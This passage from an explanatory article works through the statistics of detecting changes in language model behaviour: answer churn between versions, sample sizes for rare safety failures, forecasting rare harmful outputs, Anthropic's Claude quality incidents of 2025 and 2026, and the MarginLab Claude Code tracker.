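| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

Churn was about thirteen times the net change for Llama and ten times for Qwen. (The Llama percentages correspond to about 220 and 206 questions, but Cacioli's own counts are 321 and 270.) Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

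The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these changes. Cacioli used a single standard error for all questions in a pair, which is small because many questions always had the same result. For Llama, a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance alone will produce a shift at least that large about 50% of the time. But half of the changes that Cacioli counted for Llama were of five answers in ten or more, which chance produces for such a question only about 4% of the time, and for Qwen the median was nine in ten. Much of the churn is therefore real, although the exact percentages are doubtful.

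In Cacioli's shuffling test, Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed the 299 that shuffled labels could produce. That figure is about the upper limit one would expect if each of the 560 changed questions had an even chance of being a gain or a loss. The shuffle therefore seems to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes are real rather than noise.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, made a stricter measurement on commercial models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, in July and August 2026. To count as reliable, a change had to pass Fisher's exact test, with a correction for testing many questions at once, and amount to at least 20 points. When they shuffled each question's answers between versions 1,000 times, this procedure found no reliable changes. With the real labels, it found gains and losses in every comparison:

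| Versions compared | Benchmark | Change in average, points | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
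| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The last row shows the same pattern as the programming result from 2023. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that allows small differences in format. The fall is 3.9 points under the strict rule and 0.04 under the loose one.

These shares would be lower on many popular benchmarks. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and rejected others, such as MMLU-Pro, where the models consistently passed or consistently failed nearly every question. Their method required 135,000 responses for three models, but a single run per version can't replace it, because one answer from each version is never enough to show that performance on a particular question has changed. A paired test such as McNemar's also misses changes that cancel out, since it compares the number of gains with the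 number of losses.

### Failures too rare for the average to show

A rare failure hardly affects the average. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses and an update raises this to three, its safety score falls from 99.99% to 99.97%. For rare failures, the variance of a single score is almost equal to the failure rate, so two fresh samples with 80% power need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0003) / 0.0002² ≈ 78,000 responses each.

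Samples of that size contain about 8 failures before the update and 24 after it. With only 10,000 responses from each version, the tester would expect one failure before the update and three after it. The older version would then show at least as many failures as the newer one about 22% of the time.

Rates like these occur in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI found hateful content that broke its rules in 11.4 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5 and 38.0 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.1. Detecting that rise would take about 55,000 responses from each model, which a company can easily get from its own traffic but which would be expensive for an outside tester to collect.

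Safety tests often find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n responses can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A test of 1,000 responses without a failure therefore can't rule out a rate just under 30 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 3 in 10,000 takes 10,000 responses without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

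The rule of three assumes that the tester recognises every failure. When OpenAI searched about 700,000 responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, it assumed only that its audit would notice a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also allowed for up to ten new kinds and arrived at 2.9 per 100,000, about seven times as high. They note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

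### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way around these sample sizes. Their work at Anthropic starts from the observation that a query which gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one on the five-hundredth attempt. They call the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and they use the highest ones in a small test to predict how high they will go among many more queries:

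1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of m queries, for example by sampling many answers to each and counting the harmful ones.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of the m queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

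The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, where p is the query's elicitation probability. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the riskiest 1 in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent goes from −3 to −2, so the factor is two thirds. A line through just these two points gives a probability of 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

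Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

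Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. Sampling whole answers is closer to real use but takes much more computation, and Jones and colleagues tried it only on a smaller scale. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The method assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones, which won't hold if attackers adapt. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also successfully predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but it extrapolated much less far, from about 2,300 queries to 5,400.

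An error of a factor of ten is acceptable when the question is whether a failure will ever happen, but it is too large to show that a failure rate has tripled. The riskiest queries are more useful for detecting that change. If an update raises the failure rate on them from 1% to 3%, about 770 responses from each version are enough, compared with 78,000 for the same tripling in ordinary traffic. The tester has to take new measurements of both versions, because the high failure rates used to choose the queries were partly luck and will tend to fall on a second run even if the model hasn't changed. The result also applies only to those queries, so the test could miss an update that makes the model fail on a new kind of request.

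## Two periods in which Claude got worse and evaluations missed it

Like a rare failure, a fault that affects only a small part of a company's traffic barely changes the average. This has happened twice at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Users complained for weeks in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, before the company traced the causes, most of which its evaluations had missed.

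### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads requests over its servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic started rolling out a fix on 4 September and finished two weeks later.

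The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models occasionally produced words that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September, and the larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August. In an earlier notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic said the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

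The third bug came from an attempted repair. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. On 25 or 26 August (the report gives both dates), Anthropic rewrote this step and removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding a deeper bug. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

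Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It gives several reasons for the delay. It had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problems users were reporting because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made failures harder to find and reproduce. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause.

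Suppose that in every 100 tasks a fault causes errors in 20 that the model would otherwise have passed, and that the model repairs 18 of them. The pass rate falls by only two points, which takes about 4,700 tasks to detect against a known baseline of 60%. Users still see all 20 errors and have to wait for each repair. A tester who also counted errors made during the tasks would need far fewer tasks to detect the fault.

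### How a small share of traffic dilutes a fault

If a fault affects a share q of requests and lowers their pass rate by d, the overall pass rate falls by q × d. The sample size needed to detect the fall is therefore proportional to 1/(q × d)².

Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Assume, purely for illustration, that misrouting lowered the pass rate by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. With a known baseline and 80% power, the usual formula gives:

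| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average, points | Scored requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's Bedrock service) | 0.036 | 14.5 million |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 0.16 | 735,000 |
| 16% (worst hour, 31 August) | 3.2 | 1,840 |
| 100% | 20 | 47 |

The share of misrouted requests rose by a factor of 20 between 5 August and the worst hour, so the required sample fell by a factor of 400. The sample sizes depend heavily on the assumed loss, but even if misrouting lowered scores by 40 points, detecting the early fault would have taken about 184,000 scored requests.

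A test of ordinary size would probably have missed the worst hour too. With 500 tasks, a tester has only about a 31% chance of detecting a drop of 3.2 points.

Recording which server handled each request would have helped much more. Forty-seven misrouted requests are enough to show a 20-point drop, and at 0.8% of traffic a tester would collect that many from about 5,900 requests instead of 735,000. When a tester scores the affected group separately, the traffic needed is proportional to 1/q rather than 1/q², where q is the affected share of traffic. But the tester must think of dividing the scores by server before knowing that servers are the problem, and dividing them by chip, region and application as well raises the chance of a false alarm.

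### Why some users noticed at once

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This didn't change the average, but it concentrated the harm on fewer users. If Anthropic had routed every request independently, each user would have lost about 0.16 points at first, which nobody would notice. If routing had been completely sticky, one user in 125 would have lost 20 points and the rest would have lost nothing. The real routing was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some of them were affected much more than others.

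A user stuck on a faulty server could have noticed a 20-point drop in pass rate within about 47 tasks. But Anthropic also hears from users who are just unlucky. Suppose 100,000 people each give Claude ten tasks in a week and complain if it passes two or fewer. If the true pass rate is 60%, this happens to about 1.2% of them by chance, so Anthropic receives about 1,230 complaints in a normal week. If 0.8% of users are stuck on servers with a 40% pass rate, it receives about 1,350, and only one in ten of those comes from a user on a faulty server. If 16% of users are stuck on such servers, it receives about 3,700.

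In early August, users' reports looked like normal variation, and on 29 August they spiked. The first increase was hard to recognise because news coverage, new releases and changes in what people use the model for also affect how much they complain. Chance alone would move a weekly total of 1,230 reports by only about 35, but having more users doesn't average out those other influences. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

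### Why tests outside production could not find the routing error

Anthropic ran regular evaluations before the incident. Afterwards it promised to run them continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like this one, which implies it hadn't been doing so.

If a test sends its questions directly to a correctly configured server, they bypass the faulty router and q is zero. As the sample grows, the average approaches 60%, the server's true pass rate, but the chance of an alarm stays at 5%, whether the tester runs 500 tasks or five million. A larger sample reduces the standard error, but the tester is still measuring a different system from the one people use.

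Evaluations may have missed the third bug for a similar reason. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so tests under other conditions could have given correct results every time.

The corrupted answers are a different case because testers could have found them by searching for unexpected characters. Suppose the fault put stray foreign characters into one answer in 1,000 and lowered the pass rate on those answers by 20 percentage points. The average would fall by 0.02 points, and a tester would need 47 million scored requests to detect the drop. But a healthy model almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so a single case is strong evidence of a fault. A search through about 1,600 answers would have an 80% chance of finding one, and it would need no answer key. Anthropic has since added a check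 for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second incident affected Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), it also had three causes, this time in the products built around the models. The API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected.

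On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic reports that its evaluations had detected "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended medium effort on the forum Hacker News as the best balance for most users. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. An average can measure a loss accurately without showing whether customers will accept it. A small average loss can also consist of a large loss on the hardest tasks and none on the rest, and Anthropic gave no breakdown.

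On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

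On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives before a user's request. Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command) and at most 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no sign of harm.

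While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed single lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations each time, a method called ablation. One of these evaluations showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on 20 April.

### What a 3% drop means

The reported 3% drop could mean three percentage points or 3% of the previous score. At a pass rate of 60%, detecting a three-point drop takes about 2,100 tasks against a known baseline, or about 4,200 in each of two fresh samples. A relative drop of 3% would be only 1.8 points, and detecting it would take about 5,800 or 11,600 tasks respectively. A paired comparison, running the same tasks with and without the line, would take fewer.

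Anthropic also didn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained, which affects how much weight the result deserves. If there were 20 evaluations, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by accident, at least one would show a false drop about 40% of the time. But the same evaluation showed a drop for two models, which would happen by accident only about 1% of the time if the two results were independent. Testing ten lines this way would raise that probability to about 12%. The evidence against the length limit is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. It was easily good enough to justify removing one line, since doing so has little downside.

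InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original set of evaluations was too narrow to detect the drop. That is the most likely explanation, since a broader set found it. But without the sample sizes, nobody outside the company can rule out that the original set included the right kind of task but too few of them. The several weeks of testing offer little reassurance, because if Anthropic reran the same tasks throughout, the extra runs gave no information about any others. The report adds that the line lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of the line without those changes could have shown no drop at any sample size.

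### Too few samples or the wrong samples

Larger samples would have solved only a small part of these problems. They could have revealed the routing error at its peak, if the tests went through the production router, and they might have revealed the effect of the length limit. Detecting the effect of the lower reasoning effort didn't require a larger sample, because Anthropic had already measured it.

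The caching bug needed a different kind of test, because a test that starts a new session and finishes within the hour never triggers it. For an evaluation made up of such tests, q was zero. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions that he had left open for later, after closing dozens more a few days before. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, which would put q above one half for his use.

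Suppose again that the bug lowered scores by 20 points in the sessions it affected. If a tester let one session in ten sit idle for an hour, the average would fall by two points and detection would take about 4,700 tasks. If every session included the pause, 47 would be enough. Changing the sample takes much less testing here than enlarging it, but only a tester who already suspects that pauses matter would know to make that change. Nobody can test every combination of pauses, settings, prompts and servers, and the staff who might have found this one by accident were often using a different build from the public's.

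### What user reports added

Users did encounter these conditions, because together they used Claude in more ways than any test set covered. In 2025 their reports of problems with Opus 3 led Anthropic to remove the third bug from that model, eight days after removing it from Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the first two bugs the company resolved. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had ultimately made the fixes possible.

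Reports of this kind are good at showing where to look but much worse at showing how large a change is, or whether there has been one. The technology news site VentureBeat described an example from April 2026. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. But the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that on the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen by only 2.2 points, mostly because of a single answer. If the first result had been five passes in six tasks, its 95% Wilson interval would run from 44% to 97%, so a second run could easily have scored 68% without any change in the model, even on comparable tasks.

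Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, had much more data. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that since February Claude had been reasoning less, stopping early more often and doing less research before editing code. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified.

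The dates fit less well, since the first of those causes began on 4 March. Cherny pointed to another change, from 9 February, which let Opus 4.6 decide for itself how long to think. He also said that Claude Code had stopped saving the visible reasoning in its session files, which had probably distorted her estimate of how much the model was thinking. The missing reasoning is a weaker explanation for the shift from research to editing, because the files still recorded tool calls. Her logs held a quarter of a million of these calls, enough to show very precisely that Claude's behaviour changed in her work. But all of the data came from one user, and her projects may have changed over the same months.

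Some outside measurements were weaker evidence than they appeared. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of how much the quality of Claude's code had suffered. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Detecting a one-point difference near 50% takes about 39,000 tasks per model. The tests also compared three different models, so they couldn't show that any one of them had got worse.

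Yet the complaints were right overall, and Anthropic was wrong in its first response to them. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later presented some of the changes as being for users' benefit. Its clean test results were part of the trouble, because they seemed to show that nothing was wrong. A clean result is evidence against a fault only if the test would probably have detected it, and these tests were unlikely to detect most of the faults.

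### The remedies

After the first incident, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, continuous evaluation on production systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback without giving up privacy. The 2026 incident is a partial test of those promises. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected, which suggests that it had become better at monitoring the systems that failed in 2025. The new faults were in the product built on top of those systems.

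In April 2026 the company announced further measures:

- More of its staff will use the same build of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with ablations of single lines.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout.
- Anthropic will improve its automated code review. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

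Most of these affect which samples the company collects rather than how many. The gradual rollout also gives the company a better baseline, because it can compare users who have the change with users who don't in the same week. News coverage or a shift in what people ask for then affects both groups alike. If a tenth of the scores come from the new version, detecting a three-point drop takes about 2,300 scores from the new version and about 20,900 from the old one. But a rollout reveals a fault only if the company measures something that the fault affects. In 2025 the three bugs got through even though Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first.

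No public follow-up seems to have measured how well the April measures work. InfoQ mentions a user who said that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after their announced removal, and that countering them improved the results. InfoQ took this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's impression is weak evidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic removed most of the prompt later in 2026 because its newer Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions. A shorter prompt also leaves fewer lines to test, though Anthropic didn't give that as the reason. Customers who want to know whether Claude Code has changed still depend on Anthropic's word or on outside tests.

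## A public tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the AI developers, runs one of these outside tests. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks and publishes the pass rate for the day, week and month. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company built the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, so that someone outside Anthropic could detect the next decline.

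The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model has to change existing software. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Scale AI, which made the benchmark, reports in *SWE-Bench Pro* that a solution changes 107 lines of code on average and that the best models at first solved about 23% of the tasks. MarginLab uses its own selection, apparently the same 50 tasks every day.

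### The alert of January 2026

In late January 2026 the tracker reported a significant fall. Claude Code, then running the model Opus 4.5, had passed 54% of 655 runs over the previous month, 4.1 points below a baseline of 58%. MarginLab's stated thresholds for a significant change were 14.0 points for a day, 5.6 for a week and 3.4 for a month. Many programmers felt the alert confirmed their own experience, while others criticised the statistics.

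A four-point shortfall is far too small to see on any single day but can still show up over a month, because a day's average has a standard error of 7.0 points, while an average of 655 runs has one of 1.9. Critics were therefore mistaken in one of their objections, that the drop could not be significant when the 95% interval around almost every daily result contained 58%.

The usual margin for the month, against a baseline known exactly, is

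1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) ≈ 3.8 points

The 4.1-point drop barely exceeds this. If the model hadn't changed, a gap of at least 4.1 points in either direction would appear about 3% of the time.

MarginLab's own threshold of 3.4 points is narrower than 3.8. The same is true of the weekly and monthly thresholds it published later, when Claude Code ran Opus 4.6, but not of the daily ones. The table assumes a baseline of 54% for Opus 4.6:

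| Period | Runs | Published threshold | Usual formula | Exact one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, January | 50 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Month, January | 655 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Day, Opus 4.6 | 50 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Week, Opus 4.6 | 350 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Month, Opus 4.6 | 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

A smaller estimate of the variance can't be the reason, because it would have narrowed the daily thresholds too. A one-sided test is a better explanation. It raises an alarm only for drops, so the full 5% false-alarm rate can apply to them, and the alarm line is closer to the baseline. With 50 runs, however, the pass rate changes in steps of two percentage points, which moves the line farther from the baseline again. At a baseline of 58%, an unchanged model passes 23 or fewer of 50 tasks about 6% of the time and 22 or fewer about 3% of the time, so the alarm line has to be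 22 passes, or 44%.

This explanation is a guess. MarginLab describes its method in terms of 95% confidence intervals and gives its thresholds with a plus-or-minus sign, which both suggest a two-sided test. The weekly threshold from January, 5.6 points, fits both the usual formula with 300 runs and the one-sided test with 250, so it doesn't show which one MarginLab used.

### The baseline is an estimate too

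All these thresholds treat the baseline as exact, but MarginLab must have measured it on some finite number of runs. If that number was also 655, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 655) ≈ 5.4 points

and the 4.1-point drop no longer passes. Even a one-sided test would need 4.5 points.

The two-sided formula requires about 4,200 baseline runs for the drop to be significant, which is 84 days of testing at 50 tasks a day. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and the tracker's graph began on 8 January, so at its normal pace MarginLab could have collected at most about 2,250 runs before the graph began. With that many, the margin is 4.3 points, and the drop is still smaller than that. A one-sided test requires only about 1,000 baseline runs, so whether the drop is significant depends on the type of test and the size of the baseline sample.

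The start date also matters, because a baseline taken when scores happened to be high would produce an apparent decline later, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A commenter suspected that MarginLab had picked 8 January because scores were high then, but there is no evidence of that. The reported 655 runs cover only 13 full days at 50 a day, while the graph covered about three weeks. If the roughly 445 missing runs formed the baseline, the margin would be 6.0 points.

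Brown describes a similar series in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* and handles the baseline more openly. Each model version gets its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days, which Brown puts at about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Separate baselines prevent an improvement between versions from hiding a later decline within one. But with 50 tasks a day, a median of 14 daily results would have a standard error of about two points.

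Brown also reports a recent slide to 52% and calls it significant, but doesn't make clear whether that figure is one day's result or a week's average. The 13-point drop is just within the 13.2-point margin for a single day's 50 tasks, but far outside the margin for a week's average. Brown sells a service for switching between models, which benefits when customers worry about drift.

### The same tasks, once a day

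Reusing the same 50 tasks, which some critics also objected to, makes a change easier to detect, because differences in difficulty cancel and only the run-to-run variance is left. If that is half of the total variance, the margin of error for the difference between two samples of 655 runs shrinks from 5.4 points to 3.8, and the January drop is significant even with an uncertain baseline.

The change would be significant if run-to-run variation made up less than about 59% of the variance. In Cacioli's small models, that share was at most about a quarter. But those models answered multiple-choice questions, while an agent takes dozens of steps on a coding task and can go wrong by chance at any of them. MarginLab could resolve this by publishing the results for each task.

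Repeating the same 50 tasks weakens any conclusion about coding in general. Suppose an update helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect on 50 tasks will then typically differ from the average over all similar tasks by 20/√50, or 2.8 points. Running the same 50 tasks for another year wouldn't reduce this error.

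Another objection was that MarginLab ran the set only once a day. The 50 runs may share a time of day, server load and software version, so they aren't fully independent. If these shared conditions shift the daily average with a standard deviation of three points, the monthly margin rises from 3.8 to 4.1 points, which is as large as the reported drop.

Several commenters argued that server load shouldn't be dismissed as noise, because if Claude does worse when the servers are busy, customers suffer and a tracker should report it. They have a point, but a single run a day is a poor way to detect this effect. If the run takes place at a quiet hour, it will miss a problem that appears only at busy ones, and if the hour varies, the tracker may show a decline caused only by the change in schedule. The tracker could instead spread the same 50 tasks over the day at no extra cost.

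### Thirty chances of a false alarm

A tester who makes 30 independent daily comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will see at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Even if only false drops count, at 2.5% a day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 53%. So a statistically significant day in a month of daily results is very weak evidence that the model has changed.

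This objection applies less to the January alert, which came from the monthly average. Each 30-day average shares 29 of its days with the previous day's average, so checking it daily for a month is far from running thirty independent tests. But the repeated checks still give more than one chance of a false alert, and MarginLab also watched the daily and weekly averages. The chance that an unchanged model would set off some alert during the month is therefore higher than the 3% calculated above. MarginLab could instead use a test designed for repeated checks.

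Another public tracker, AI Stupid Level, avoids plain thresholds on daily scores. Its *AI drift detection* argues that such thresholds either go off constantly or are too loose to catch a real decline. The tracker uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up the shortfalls from the average so far and raises an alarm when the total is large enough. One bad day then has little effect, but the alarm for a real change arrives several days late.

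### Could a two-day fault explain the alert?

An engineer on the Claude Code team responded to the alert by disclosing a fault in the software around the model. Anthropic had introduced the fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The engineer didn't say what the fault did or how much harm it caused.

Two days of testing produce 100 runs, or 15% of the 655. For those runs alone to lower the monthly average by 4.1 points, their pass rate would have to fall by

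4.1 × 655 / 100 ≈ 27 points

from 58% to 31%. A fall that large would almost certainly have set off the daily alert on both days. The daily intervals that commenters described, nearly all of which contained 58%, make this unlikely. If the fault affected runs on all three dates, the necessary fall is 18 points, which is still a severe failure.

A milder fault could have pushed the drop past MarginLab's alert threshold of 3.4 points. If the fault lowered the score by five points on each of the two days, it lowered the monthly average by about 0.8 points, and without it the drop would have been 3.3 points. Most of the drop must still have come from something else, quite possibly chance.

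The same fault would be even harder to detect in the average of a full month's 1,500 runs. Even a ten-point loss over two days would lower that average by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error of 2.5 points.

### Model and software together

MarginLab runs the tasks in Claude Code rather than through a test program of its own. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code and the most capable model available. The score therefore measures the performance a customer gets, but a change in the score doesn't show whether the model or the software changed.

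The software changed a lot during the month of the alert. *Claude Codes #3*, by thezvi, records an upgrade to version 2.1.9 and later releases up to 2.1.14. Planning mode, in which Claude writes a plan before editing any code, also began to clear the earlier conversation automatically once the user accepted the plan. Some programmers welcomed this because they already did it by hand. Others found that Claude lost details it had learned while reading the code. If MarginLab's tasks used planning mode, this change could have moved the score in either direction without any change to the model.

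In the spring of 2026, testing the model through the API would have missed all three changes that made Claude Code worse, but a test like MarginLab's had a chance of detecting them.

A tester could separate the effects of the model and the software by running an old, fixed version of Claude Code beside the latest one on the same days. If both decline, the cause is probably the model or the servers. If only the latest declines, the likely cause is the new software. Both versions would run under the same server load, and the comparison wouldn't depend on an old baseline. With 1,500 runs of each in a month, the margin for the difference would be at most 3.5 points, but the testing would cost twice as much.

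For Opus 4.6, MarginLab later also reported the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the running time, the cost and the number of tool calls. A sudden rise in tool calls at an unchanged pass rate, for example, shows that the agent is working differently, but not necessarily worse.

### What more precision would cost

A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, which SWE-Bench Pro builds on, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, compared with the tracker's 50.

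If the 300 tasks stay the same each day and half of the variance again comes from differences between tasks, the daily margin against a known baseline falls from 9.7 points to 1.8 with five runs per task and 1.2 with ten. If the tester draws 300 new tasks every day, the margins are 4.3 and 4.1 points, so going from five runs to ten narrows the margin by only 0.2 points.

MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 each, but it used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At API prices, the recommended schedule would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day, or $90,000 to $270,000 a month. The main benefit would be speed, because 50 tasks a day also add up to 1,500 runs in a month. Under the same assumptions, the average of those runs is as precise as one day of 300 tasks run five times. A fault that lasts two days may not show up in the monthly average,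 but a lasting change of a few points eventually will.

At $2 to $3 a run, the cost of detecting a drop from a known baseline of 58% with 80% power is as follows. For simplicity, the table uses the full variance, without any saving from repeated tasks:

| True drop | Runs needed | Time at 50 runs a day | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 191 | 4 days | $380–$570 |
| 5 points | 764 | 16 days | $1,500–$2,300 |
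| 3 points | 2,122 | 43 days | $4,200–$6,400 |
| 1 point | 19,098 | 382 days | $38,000–$57,000 |

The last row is out of reach for a small tracker, since Anthropic is likely to replace the model before the year is over.

The supply of good tasks also limits how many a tracker can run. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in two of its indices with DeepSWE, which draws on private code to reduce the risk that models have seen the answers in training. DeepSWE has only 113 problems, so a tracker that used it could not run 300 different ones.

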